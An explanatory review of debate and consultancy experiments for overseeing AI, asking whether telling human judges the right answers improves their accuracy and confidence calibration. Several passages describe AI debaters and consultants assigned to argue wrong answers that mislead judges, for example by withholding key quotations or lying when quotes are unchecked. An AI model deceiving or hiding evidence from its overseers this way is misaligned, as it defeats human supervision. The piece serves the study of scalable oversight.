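Michael and colleagues also report that every judge in the top half reached at least 90% accuracy in human debates. Some of this must be luck. A judge with a true accuracy of 84% would judge eight debates without a mistake about 25% of the time, and 18 debates about 4% of the time. With 19 participants, a few perfect records over a handful of debates would not be surprising.

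The mixed-effects model is meant to separate skill from luck, and its estimates suggest that judges differed moderately in skill in human debate. A judge one standard deviation below the typical judge would be right about 79% of the time, and one the same distance above, about 90% of the time. In AI consultancy, the corresponding range is 52% to 97%. Estimates from 76 sessions are uncertain, but judges seem to have differed much more when questioning GPT-4. One possible reason is that some had found ways to get it to reveal when it was defending a wrong answer, and others had not yet.

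Experience alone may be a poor predictor of who judges well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested people on debates that included arguments designed around a cognitive bias. Judges who reported more expertise were no more accurate, on any of the study's measures. Those who reported being very familiar with detective stories and mystery puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who reported being least familiar. Knowing about the bias did not help people resist it. Expertise was self-reported, though, and someone can have years of experience with arguments without learning which of their verdicts were wrong.

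### Mistakes that practice might remove

The mistakes themselves give some idea of how much judges still had to learn. Michael and colleagues examined every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled the causes, with more than one label where several applied. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The most relevant causes were:

| Cause of the mistake | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
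|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| Dishonest side appealed to a false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Judge misread the question | 4 | 1 |
| Judge stopped right after switching answers | 2 | 1 |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 11 | 5 |
| Honest side did not respond to the other debater | 5 | 0 |
| Question was faulty | 3 | 1 |
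| Judge could not get key evidence from the consultant | – | 13 |

In eight of the 24 failed debates, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching answers, so nobody had a chance to correct the judge's reasoning. One of these debates was about "The Avenger", a story in which a supremely logical man named Robert kills his creator. The question asked what the opening scene reveals about Robert. The honest debater argued that he was torn by emotion, and quoted the line about a tear running down his cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert's claim, from another part of the story, that he did not understand feelings. The judge objected that the honest debater relied on "early information" and stopped after one round, assigning 70% probability to the wrong answer. Another round would have lowered the judge's score by 0.05 points, but the honest debater could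 have used it to point out that the question was about the opening scene.

Feedback could teach judges to wait, since those who keep losing points after quick verdicts may slow down. Researchers could also solve the problem without teaching judges to wait. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind, or rewarding correct verdicts more strongly. At best, if waiting had corrected all eight mistakes, accuracy would have been about 90%, but some judges would have stayed wrong. It's also unclear how risky early stopping was, because the researchers labeled only the failures and their figures don't show how many judges stopped after one round and were right.

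Practice could also reduce how often judges miss a clear argument. The judge of the debate about "The Cool War" missed one but recovered when the debater pointed it out. In nine of the failed debates, however, the judge never took the missed argument into account. Some of these may be the same debates that ended too early, so the two problems together affected between nine and 17 debates. Correcting all of them would have raised accuracy to between 90% and 95%, and the upper end of that range is above the estimated limit of 92.5%.

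### Mistakes that judges cannot fix alone

In 11 of the 24 failed debates, or 46%, the honest debater used the evidence poorly. Judges cannot see the story, so they cannot weigh a decisive passage unless someone quotes it. In a questionnaire that Khan and colleagues gave their own judges, 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. Judges can ask for more evidence, and a better question might have changed the outcome of some of these debates, but the main remedy is a better honest debater. Michael and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer as debaters improve, though they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve as well.

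Better judging also doesn't help when the question is flawed. One question about a story called "Rx" asked for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors. In the story they are medicine and surgery, but the two options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". One debater immediately told the judge that both answers were wrong. The judge was "deeply confused", put 60% on "Unknown", and learned that this was the official answer. Feedback on such a question rewards judges for guessing what the question's writer had in mind and teaches them very little about weighing evidence.

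The most common problem in consultancy, seen in 13 of the 25 failures, was that the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A skilled judge can sometimes get it. In a session on the story "Muck Man", the judge had to identify the main benefit of becoming a changeling, a person whose body doctors have altered for life on another planet. The consultant argued for superhuman powers, but the correct answer was efficient labor and shorter prison sentences.

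At one point the judge gave the wrong answer a 75% probability. But each quotation came with numbers showing its position in the story, so the judge could see where the consultant had skipped something, and asked for the missing text. The consultant supplied more of it but left a gap in the middle. The judge insisted on the rest, which was "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", and moved to 90% for the correct answer.

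Other judges could learn to do this, and feedback after a failed consultancy might prompt them to try. But Michael and colleagues describe the outcome as atypical. They expect the technique to work less well when the source is much longer or the consultant is better at hiding important information.

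## Experiments that withhold feedback from judges

Judges in the New York University study could improve from one verdict to the next, so its averages mix judges at different stages of learning. Researchers can limit this learning by not telling judges which answers were correct. In late 2023, Khan and colleagues gave judges correctness feedback on 24 practice questions and none after that, "to reduce learning effects".

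### Practice on easy questions

The team hired 30 fluent English speakers as judges through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each judge answered 24 questions, six in each of four protocols. In *static* debate and consultancy, the judge read a finished transcript and gave a verdict. In the *interactive* versions, the judge could also comment or ask questions between rounds. AI models did all the debating and consulting.

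After judges answered each question, the software showed them the correct answer, as it did in New York. It also showed a score for their confidence, which many of them misunderstood.

The practice questions came from an easy part of QuALITY and were about articles from the online magazine *Slate*. All later questions came from the HARD subset and were about science-fiction stories. Khan and colleagues did not tell the judges the answers to these hard questions because they wanted a method that could carry over from easy questions with known answers to hard questions whose answers are not known.

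This makes the study a kind of transfer test. But all 30 people went through the training, so there was no untrained comparison group. The results show how well trained judges did on harder questions, but not how much of their accuracy came from the training.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

In the second week, the judges answered 24 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues then dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality, which left 21 people.

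The team ignored accuracy at this stage because a supervisor with no answer key could not select judges by accuracy either. They later found that accuracy ranked the judges in much the same order as agreement did. That makes sense when most judges are usually right, since a judge who often disagrees with the majority is then often wrong. But if a false argument persuaded most of the judges, selecting by agreement would penalize the few who rejected it.

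Selection can also look like a benefit of training. Suppose the 21 people who stayed were right 88% of the time and the nine who left would have been right 75% of the time. The whole group would then average 84%, and the departures would have raised accuracy by four points without anyone learning anything.

### Seven preliminary experiments and a test

Over the next five weeks, the judges took part in seven preliminary experiments, which the team used to improve the AI debaters and the procedure. The final test began on December 20, 2023.

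| Start (2023) | Questions | Judgments | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9 | 32 | 567 | GPT-4 debaters, with no selection among drafts |
| November 15 | 16 | 152 | GPT-4-Turbo debaters; another model picked the most persuasive of four drafts |
| November 16 | 16 | 170 | New prompt to make debaters clash more |
| November 24 | 16 | 336 | Debates only; debaters revised a draft after criticism |
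| November 30 | 32 | 578 | New prompts and a new model to pick drafts; short arguments compared with long ones |
| December 7 | 16 | 318 | Consultants could write twice as much per turn as debaters |
| December 12 | 16 | 241 | Interactive sessions only; new consultant prompt |
| December 20 (test) | 47 | 953 | Best of 16 drafts for every debater and consultant |

In the test, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Debate's advantage was clear in the static sessions (p = 0.001) but only just significant in the interactive ones (p = 0.048). In a later experiment without transcripts, people who saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy in debate, which surprised the researchers.

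The team also took care not to give judges hints about the answers. The software chose the consultant's side at random for each session instead of giving every judge equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants. With equal numbers, a judge who had agreed with the first few consultants would have had reason to doubt the rest.

### Why steady accuracy is not a learning curve

Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across the experiments in the table, but they differed too much to tell whether judges stop improving when they get no feedback. Each experiment used new questions, because people remember stories they have heard about, and most also changed the prompts, the models or the length of the arguments. Harder questions could have hidden an improvement in judging. Better honest debaters could also have kept accuracy up while the judges grew tired or careless.

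The range is also narrow enough that chance could explain most of it. If half of the 152 judgments in the second experiment were of debates, debate accuracy in that experiment has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. Judges also had little room to improve, since even people with the full text miss some HARD questions, although Khan and colleagues used only the clearest ones.

One later result suggests that the debaters affected accuracy more than the judges' experience did. In January 2024, people judged debates between weaker AI models, and accuracy was lower than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models.

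Even if nothing else had changed, the series would have measured the effect of practice without feedback. The 21 judges made 2,362 preliminary judgments, or about 112 each. Including the 48 questions from training and selection, a typical judge had seen about 160 transcripts before the test, compared with about 22 verdicts per person in the entire New York study. Judges can learn a lot from that much practice, such as how to read transcripts quickly and what GPT-4's arguments usually look like, but without feedback they cannot find out whether a style of argument they have come to trust usually comes from the honest side.

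### Debate when judges can read the passage

Some earlier experiments found no benefit from debate. In a one-turn experiment, people read a single argument for each of two answers and had limited time to scan the passage. The arguments did not make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) followed up by adding a second turn, in which professional writers attacked the original arguments.

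Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. They always had the passage and some extracts from it, and in one condition they also saw the arguments. They could abstain if they were unsure. When the incentive to abstain was weak, judges who saw both turns of argument were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judgments made without arguments. When the incentive was stronger, the figures fell to 64.7% and 66.7%, mainly because judges abstained more often. Neither difference between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

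The most likely reason for the contrast with later studies is that these judges could look things up themselves instead of relying on debaters' quotations.

It is less clear whether the judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment learned which of their answers were right. The writers could see how many of three judges had chosen the answer they were defending, but the paper's main account of the judging procedure mentions no feedback for judges. It would therefore be unsafe to count the experiment as evidence about judging either with or without feedback.

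The judges had other ways to tell how they were doing. In a pilot, they judged each question from the arguments or extracts alone and then opened the passage, where they could see whether a writer had misled them. The researchers kept the 16 most accurate of the 32 pilot judges, so those invited to the main experiment could infer that they had done well. This kind of selection requires an answer key, which Khan and colleagues had avoided using.

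### Repeated judging of claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. These judges assessed an average of 6.6 claims each in consultancy. The researchers then chose 51 of them for debate, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, and these 51 judged an average of 8.8 claims each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the debaters and consultants.

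In each session, the judge marked a claim as true or false, went through three rounds with the AI, judged the claim again and explained the decision. The description of the interface includes no step that shows the right answer, which suggests that judges got no correctness feedback. However, the claims were about the real world, so curious judges could have looked them up afterwards.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. But the judges all did consultancy first, so those who went on to debate had more practice and had passed an extra round of selection. Their accuracy before the debates was only 1.8 points higher than the accuracy before consultancy, which suggests that they didn't know much more about the claims. They may have become better at using an AI's arguments, though, which would show up only in their final answers. Part of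 the 10-point gap between the protocols could come from practice or selection.

In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one. The judge was still right at the end in only 49.3% of these sessions. Without feedback, judges in the other sessions could start their next one believing that the consultant had corrected them.

### One debate per person

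The study in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) had 507 participants across five conditions, and nobody judged more than one debate. The researchers chose this design partly so that one debate could not influence a person's judgment of the next.

The debates covered little-known developments in science and technology. For example, a participant might believe that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, and then read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s had supported early research into them or restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for three turns each, with a limit of 100 words per turn. The judges were at a disadvantage because they knew less about the subject and were probably less capable than the model, not because a passage was hidden from them.

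Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028), which fits 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which fits 41 and then 39 correct answers from 80 people.

The improvement with debate is encouraging, but its size is uncertain for two reasons. First, the debate group started well below 50%, so guessing again at random after the debate would have raised its accuracy to about 50% and produced roughly half of the reported gain. Second, the two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, differ by less than their changes do. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

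Another group of participants read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is close to the accuracy on the debated question but not significantly better than chance. If this effect is real, participants learned something about supersonic aircraft that they could apply to other questions on the topic. This design cannot show whether they also learned to judge debates.

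### Why the accuracies cannot be subtracted

An experiment with one debate per person measures untrained judges, and one with continuous feedback measures judges who are still learning. An experiment that trains judges and then stops the feedback measures what they can do with skills they already have. This is closest to how supervisors would have to work on questions without known answers.

| Study | Correctness feedback | Debaters | Task | Accuracy after debate |
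|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | After every verdict | People | Hidden passage | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | On 24 practice questions only | GPT-4-Turbo | Hidden passage | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | No reveal described | GPT-4o | Claims about COVID-19 | 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | None before the only debate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Unfamiliar science and technology | 57.6% |

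Subtracting one row's figure from another's gives implausible estimates of the effect of feedback. The first two rows would suggest that continuous feedback lowers judges' accuracy by four percentage points, and the second and last rows that a week of practice on easy questions raises it by 30.

The first two studies look the most comparable, since both used hard QuALITY questions about science fiction. But Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as clear, while some of the official answers in the New York study were doubtful.

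Judges in New York also sometimes ended a debate too soon. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to avoid this problem, so their judges didn't need feedback to learn not to stop early. Either difference could explain the four-point gap, as could the use of human debaters in one study and AI debaters in the other.

The last two studies differ even more from the others, because judges reading about COVID-19 or an unfamiliar technology have no verified quotations to rely on and may also have to give up a mistaken belief. When debaters quote a story hidden from the judge, software checks the quotations word for word. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate because debaters with the wrong answer found it easier to lie.

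Comparing each group's improvement doesn't solve the problem, because improvement also depends on how much the debaters could reveal, how strongly the judges held their first opinions and how the researchers selected the judges. In the hidden-passage task, debate added 28 percentage points to the 60% that people achieved without transcripts. It added 16 points in the study of unfamiliar technologies and seven in the study of COVID-19 claims.

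### The missing comparison

None of these experiments randomly assigned some judges to get correctness feedback and others to go without it. An experiment that did could work like this:

1. All judges read the same set of debates and give verdicts without learning the answers. This shows how accurate they are at the start.
2. The researchers randomly divide the judges into two groups. Both groups then judge the same practice debates, but only one learns the correct answer after each verdict. The other spends the same amount of time rereading the transcript.
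3. Both groups take the same final test, with new stories and no feedback.

The effect of feedback is the difference between the two groups' improvements:

effect = (final − initial accuracy with feedback) − (final − initial accuracy without feedback)

Suppose both groups start at 78% accuracy, and the group with feedback finishes at 88% while the other finishes at 82%. Feedback would then have added six of the first group's ten percentage points of improvement. The other four would have come from practice, easier questions in the final test or anything else that affected both groups.

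Neither group can receive feedback during the final test. If both groups saw the correct answers, the untrained group would start learning during the test and the difference between the groups would shrink. If only the trained group continued to see them, the test would measure both what those judges had retained and what they were still learning.

Recorded transcripts would stop the debaters from adapting and ensure that both groups faced the same arguments. They would also prevent judges from asking questions. This matters little for debate, since judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, but it would be a serious limitation in consultancy, where judges may need to learn to draw out hidden evidence.

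In consultancy, the researchers would also need to choose the consultant's side independently for each session. Otherwise, judges who learn the truth after each one could count how often the consultant had been right and guess the last few answers.

Khan and colleagues tried a rough version of this comparison with AI judges. They added past debates between people, together with the correct answers, to the judge's instructions. Two to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by up to six percentage points, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did not benefit. More examples did not raise accuracy further and sometimes lowered it. Examples with answers can therefore help a judge, but the experiment did not show whether the answers themselves caused the improvement, because no judge was tested on the same examples without them.

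A similar experiment with people seems feasible. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments in their four-week test, more than the roughly 650 debates needed to detect a rise from 80% to 88%. But the experiment would need more people. Splitting 21 judges into two groups leaves ten or eleven in each, so a couple of unusually good judges in one group could easily be mistaken for an effect of feedback.

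## How feedback affects judges' confidence

Judges in the New York University study learned the correct answer after every session, yet they were still overconfident when they felt most certain. In human debates, their verdicts at 95% confidence or more were right only 88% of the time. The study had no comparison group of judges who received no feedback, so it is unclear whether feedback reduced overconfidence.

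### Calibration with feedback after every verdict

The expected calibration error (ECE) of final verdicts was 0.11 in human debate, 0.16 in AI debate and 0.17 in both human and AI consultancy. Human debate had the lowest error, but part of its lead may come from having more sessions. ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out, and these gaps tend to be larger when there are fewer sessions. If verdicts were spread evenly over the five bins from 50% to 100%, perfectly calibrated judges would still have an ECE of about 0.06 in 154 debates, and of 0.07 to 0.08 in the smaller conditions.

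ECE also doesn't show whether judges were overconfident or underconfident. To find out, Michael and colleagues plotted accuracy against the probabilities that judges gave at every turn, because there were too few final verdicts to fill all the bins. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy. Between 90% and 100%, they were overconfident in all four conditions.

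AI debate had the lowest ECE on this turn-by-turn measure. This is probably weak evidence in its favor, because judges of AI debates often stayed between 50% and 60% confidence, where it is easy to be well calibrated.

A few of the official answers were doubtful, which explains some of the overconfidence in judges' most confident verdicts. Michael and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would match the official answer only about 92.5% of the time, so a judge who was 99% sure of having understood the story should have been less sure of matching the official answer. However, doubtful questions were probably rarer among the confident verdicts. For example, the judge who faced two wrong answers about the doctors in "Rx" never went above 60% confidence.

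### Calibration without continuing feedback

In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges saw correct answers only in their practice week, and they were underconfident in debate. In static debates, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and those verdicts were right 94% of the time. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the remaining verdicts, given with 55% to 70% confidence, must have been right about 77% of the time.

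The two studies measured confidence differently, so comparing them doesn't show that continuous feedback makes judges overconfident or that judges become cautious without it. Khan and colleagues' judges reported confidence in steps of five percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%, so a judge who felt 99% sure had to answer 95%. These judges were 88% accurate overall. Even if they had always chosen 95%, their average confidence would have exceeded their accuracy by only seven points.

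They also had more calibration training than the judges in New York. During the practice week, the software showed them a quadratic score, which works like the Brier score. Many judges thought they could maximize it by always giving the most confident answer. Khan and colleagues then removed the score, told judges to aim for confidence that matched their accuracy, and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. The judges did this before the main experiments, so their caution may come from the game, the instructions or the scale.

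It is understandable that the judges misunderstood the score, because a quadratic score penalizes overconfidence only mildly. A judge who is right 88% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.106 when reporting 88% and 0.118 when reporting 99%. Over a couple of dozen practice questions, random variation would easily obscure a difference that small.

These judges were underconfident, but their confidence was still useful for telling which verdicts to trust. Khan and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts on the same question by adding up the confidence given to each answer and choosing the answer with the higher total. This raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Even if judges' confidence is consistently too low, a supervisor can therefore use it to choose which verdicts to check again.

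*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that people judging claims about COVID-19, apparently without feedback, were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when their confidence was above 80%. The Brier score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy.

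Those scores warrant some caution because the COVID-19 study let judges rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Some gave less than 40% to an answer they had just chosen over the only alternative, which makes no sense as a probability. The changes in confidence are easier to interpret. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session, consultancy raised confidence in the wrong answer by 20 points and debate by about 10.

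| Study and protocol | Correctness feedback | Accuracy | Judges' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 24 practice questions | 88% | Too low |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | After every verdict | 84% | Too low below 90%, too high above |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultancy | After every verdict | 74% | Too high |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate | No reveal described | 70.1% | Too high |
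| The same study, consultancy | No reveal described | 60.0% | Too high |

Whether judges are overconfident or underconfident is more closely related to their accuracy than to whether they get feedback. In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* (1977), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people are overconfident on hard questions and become underconfident once they get more than about 80% right, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. People seem to adjust their confidence too little when a task gets harder or easier. Debate makes questions easier than consultancy does, and that alone could explain much of the difference in judges' confidence between the two.

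### What overconfidence costs

The logarithmic score in the New York University study punishes overconfidence much more than a quadratic score does. Suppose that a judge is right in 88% of debates. These are the expected scores, before the deduction for length, for different levels of stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Expected score | Loss compared with reporting 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.61 | 0.08 |
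| 88% | −0.53 | 0 |
| 95% | −0.58 | 0.05 |
| 99% | −0.81 | 0.28 |
| 99.7% | −1.01 | 0.48 |

The figure for 99% comes from

0.88 × log₂(0.99) + 0.12 × log₂(0.01) = −0.013 − 0.797 = −0.81

An honest report of 88% would score

0.88 × log₂(0.88) + 0.12 × log₂(0.12) = −0.162 − 0.367 = −0.53

The judge who reports 99% therefore loses 0.28 bits per debate (scores are in bits because they use base-2 logarithms). Each extra round deducts 0.05 bits, so this loss is about as large as the deduction for five or six extra rounds. Judges often ended debates too early, which saved them a small deduction, but if they then overstated their confidence, they lost several times what they had saved.

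Understating confidence lowers a judge's score much less than overstating it. If a judge is right in seven debates out of eight, or about 88% of the time, reporting 75% confidence is off by 13 percentage points and loses 0.08. Reporting 99% is off by 11 percentage points but loses more than three times as much. At 99.7%, the judge would score no better than by answering 50% every time.

A limit on stated confidence would prevent most of this loss without teaching judges anything. If the software in New York had capped confidence at 95%, as Khan and colleagues' software did, the judge who wanted to report 99% would have lost 0.05 instead of 0.28. But a limit also keeps judges from reporting higher confidence when it is justified, and someone who supervises an AI system may need to know whether a verdict is 95% or 99.9% likely to be right.

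The published averages suggest that the judges lost a lot of points in this way. Suppose that a judge had ignored every difference between sessions and always reported the average accuracy for that condition. The last column gives the expected score for this approach, with a deduction of 0.05 for each of the average number of rounds:

| Condition | Accuracy | Actual average score | Score for always reporting that accuracy |
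|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | −0.89 | −0.77 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | −1.24 | −1.03 |
| AI debate | 78% | −1.20 | −0.95 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | −1.16 | −0.93 |

The uniform report scores better than the judges' own confidence reports in every condition. The judges' confidence may still have been informative, since a few confident mistakes can lower a score more than many sensible distinctions raise it. But most judges could have improved their scores without getting any better at judging debates, if they had known how often people in their position were right. They had no way to know that at the start, and could learn it only very slowly from the results of their own debates.

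### Why single outcomes correct it slowly

A judge who is right 88% of the time but reports 99% confidence scores 0.17 points more than an honest judge, who reports 88%, when the verdict is right. This happens in about seven debates out of eight. When the verdict is wrong, the overconfident judge scores about 3.6 points less. Feedback after each debate therefore usually rewards overconfidence, even though overconfidence lowers the judge's average score.

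Many judges would never incur the large penalty for a confident wrong verdict, because participants judged only about eight human debates each on average. Even if all eight verdicts were highly confident, a judge with a true error rate of 12% would have a 36% chance of getting every one right (0.88⁸). The feedback would then give that judge no reason to stop reporting 99% confidence.

A single mistake is weak evidence that a judge is overconfident. A judge who claims 95% confidence should be wrong 5% of the time. If the judge initially thinks error rates of 5% and 12% are equally likely, one mistake in eight debates raises the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 58%, because one mistake in eight is not unusual at either rate.

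To tell the two error rates apart reliably, a judge would need about 100 high-confidence verdicts. The calculation uses the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.12 × 0.88)) ÷ (0.12 − 0.05)]² ≈ 100

In 100 verdicts, the judge would expect five mistakes at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. In eight verdicts, the judge would expect 0.4 mistakes at the lower rate and about one at the higher. Each participant gave only about 22 verdicts across all conditions, and many of those were not highly confident.

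Feedback exposes extreme overconfidence faster than milder overconfidence. A judge who claims 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time has only a 2% chance of making two or more mistakes in 20 verdicts. If the judge is actually wrong 12% of the time, the chance is 71%. That judge, keeping count over 20 verdicts, would probably notice that 99% was too high, but would still not know whether 95% or 88% was right.

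The researchers could instead have told judges how often verdicts at 95% confidence or more had been right across the whole group, so that judges didn't have to rely on their own records. If half of the 154 human debates ended in such verdicts, the group would have had 77 of them, close to the number needed. The average would not fit every judge, because some were more accurate than others, but it would be a better starting point than eight outcomes.

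### Calibration training in psychology

Calibration training works best when people see many results at once. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran 11 sessions in which each participant answered 200 questions and gave a probability for each answer. After every session, participants received detailed feedback on how their probabilities compared with their accuracy. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The researchers then cut the training to three sessions and found the same pattern.

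A single session in this experiment produced about as many judgments as nine participants in the New York University study made in seven months, which helps explain how people could learn in one step what the debate judges had little chance to learn. A person who gives 200 answers at 95% confidence should expect ten mistakes. With a 12% error rate, they make about 24, and a summary makes the difference obvious.

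Participants got better at using the probability scale, but this skill carried over only partly to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks that required probabilities, and none on two others. A judge may learn from debates about science fiction that "99%" should usually be "90%", but that correction may be wrong for a debate about medicine, where the error rate could be very different.

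Benson and Önkal compared kinds of feedback in *The Effects of Feedback and Training on the Performance of Probability Forecasters* (1992). Telling forecasters only what had happened made very little difference. Forecasters who received feedback on their calibration improved, again in one step instead of gradually. The debate judges in New York received feedback somewhere between these two kinds. Their scores reflected their confidence, but they could not tell from a low average whether they were overconfident, inaccurate or too slow to finish.

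Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared how performance feedback and teaching affected people answering questions about art history. Feedback reduced their overconfidence but did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Teaching them about art history made them better at this but also more overconfident. The group sessions in New York might affect debate judges in the same way as this teaching. Learning how dishonest consultants hide evidence could make judges more accurate but also overconfident.

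A few surprising results can also make people underconfident. In *Two Methods of Reducing Overconfidence* (1987), Arkes, Christensen and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned how badly they had done became underconfident on the questions that followed. A debate judge who loses 6.64 points on one verdict could overreact in the same way, although an overreaction loses far fewer points under the logarithmic score than the original mistake did.

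### Training in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence from harder questions and much longer periods. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of tournaments in which people gave probabilities for political and economic events. The organizers randomly assigned some of them to training that took less than an hour and covered principles such as starting from how often similar events have happened. In every year, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters did.

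Each year's events were different, so these gains carried over to new questions. But the training was mainly advice, and both groups could find out how their forecasts had turned out, so the difference between them shows the benefit of the advice, not the feedback. Practice separately improved accuracy, which is consistent with learning from results but could have other causes.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined the confidence of thousands of motivated forecasters over three years of the same project. They were overconfident by only about 3% overall, and training reduced this further. The remaining overconfidence was greatest in the most confident forecasts, as it was among the debate judges.

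Unlike forecasters, who predict events such as elections, debate judges have to evaluate arguments from dishonest debaters who are trying to make them confident in the wrong answer. A judge may be well calibrated against one set of debaters and overconfident against better ones, so calibration training would probably need to be repeated whenever the debaters improve.

### Learning to recognize AI-written text

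The closest research to a randomized test of feedback on debate judges is on whether people can recognize AI-generated text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants said which was which and how confident they were. The researchers randomly assigned them to learn the answer after each pair or only at the end of the experiment.

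The group with immediate feedback became more accurate and better calibrated. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. They had started with false beliefs about AI-written text, such as how stiff or readable it would be, and nothing in the task corrected those beliefs. Feedback largely removed this problem. Simply telling people whether they were right can therefore improve their calibration, at least when they get feedback every minute or so and a single mistaken belief causes many of their errors.

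Debate judges may hold similar beliefs. If a judge is sure that honest debaters answer questions readily, a few reveals could weaken that belief and make the judge less confident in every verdict that depends on it. The judge would learn faster than the calculation about 100 verdicts suggests, because they would be correcting a reason for confidence instead of estimating an error rate. This would work only if the judge could tell which belief had caused the mistake, which is easier when comparing two short texts than when judging a debate about a story they have not read.

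Other studies of AI-written text found slower or smaller gains. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues found that untrained people could not tell GPT-3's writing from human writing better than chance. Brief training with instructions or examples raised accuracy to 55% at best, and the improvement was not significant across the three kinds of text they tested. In the game used in *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023), players read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to spot where a machine had taken over from a human writer. They were then shown the right place and awarded points. Players differed widely in skill, and some improved over time when they had a good incentive.

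None of these results shows that judges would stay better calibrated against a different opponent. Milička and colleagues varied the genre of the texts, but GPT-4o produced all of the AI texts. Someone who has learned how confident to be about GPT-4o's prose could be badly overconfident about text from a model that writes differently.

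## What judges learn: general suspicion or one debater's habits

When feedback makes judges more accurate, they may have become better at weighing evidence, or they may only have noticed that one AI model quotes less of the story when it defends a wrong answer. Weighing evidence better would help with any debater, but knowing one model's habit could become useless as soon as someone replaces the model. Accuracy rises either way, so researchers can find out what judges learned only by testing them in situations where the two skills would lead to different results.

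### Five things that feedback can teach

The simplest lesson judges can learn is general suspicion. After falling for several false arguments, they may start to doubt all debaters, without getting any better at telling the honest ones from the dishonest ones.

A judge can also learn debater-specific cues, signs of dishonesty that hold for one debater but may fail for another. In the New York University study, participants could see one another's names after filling in the feedback form, so a judge could connect a colleague's style of arguing with the correct answer. But judges had few chances to study any one person. If everyone judged equally often, each judge met human debaters and consultants about 21 times, spread over 18 colleagues. That judge also had about nine sessions with GPT-4, which always argued from the same set of prompts, so its habits were much easier to learn than any colleague's.

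Judges can learn some lessons about the protocol that have nothing to do with who is lying, such as waiting another round after changing their minds or asking for the text between two quotations.

Judges can also learn about the people who wrote the questions. Every reveal gives them another example of which answers those writers considered correct and what mistakes the writers made. The questions contain some hints, since people in the study by Khan and colleagues chose correctly 60% of the time without seeing any arguments. The New York judges usually began close to 50%, so they seem to have made little use of these hints at first. They could have used them later to settle close decisions.

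Fifth, judges might get better at weighing evidence. They might notice more often when a quotation does not support the claim next to it, or when a debater has left an important objection unanswered. Supervisors of AI systems would want this skill most, because it should carry over to new debaters and subjects.

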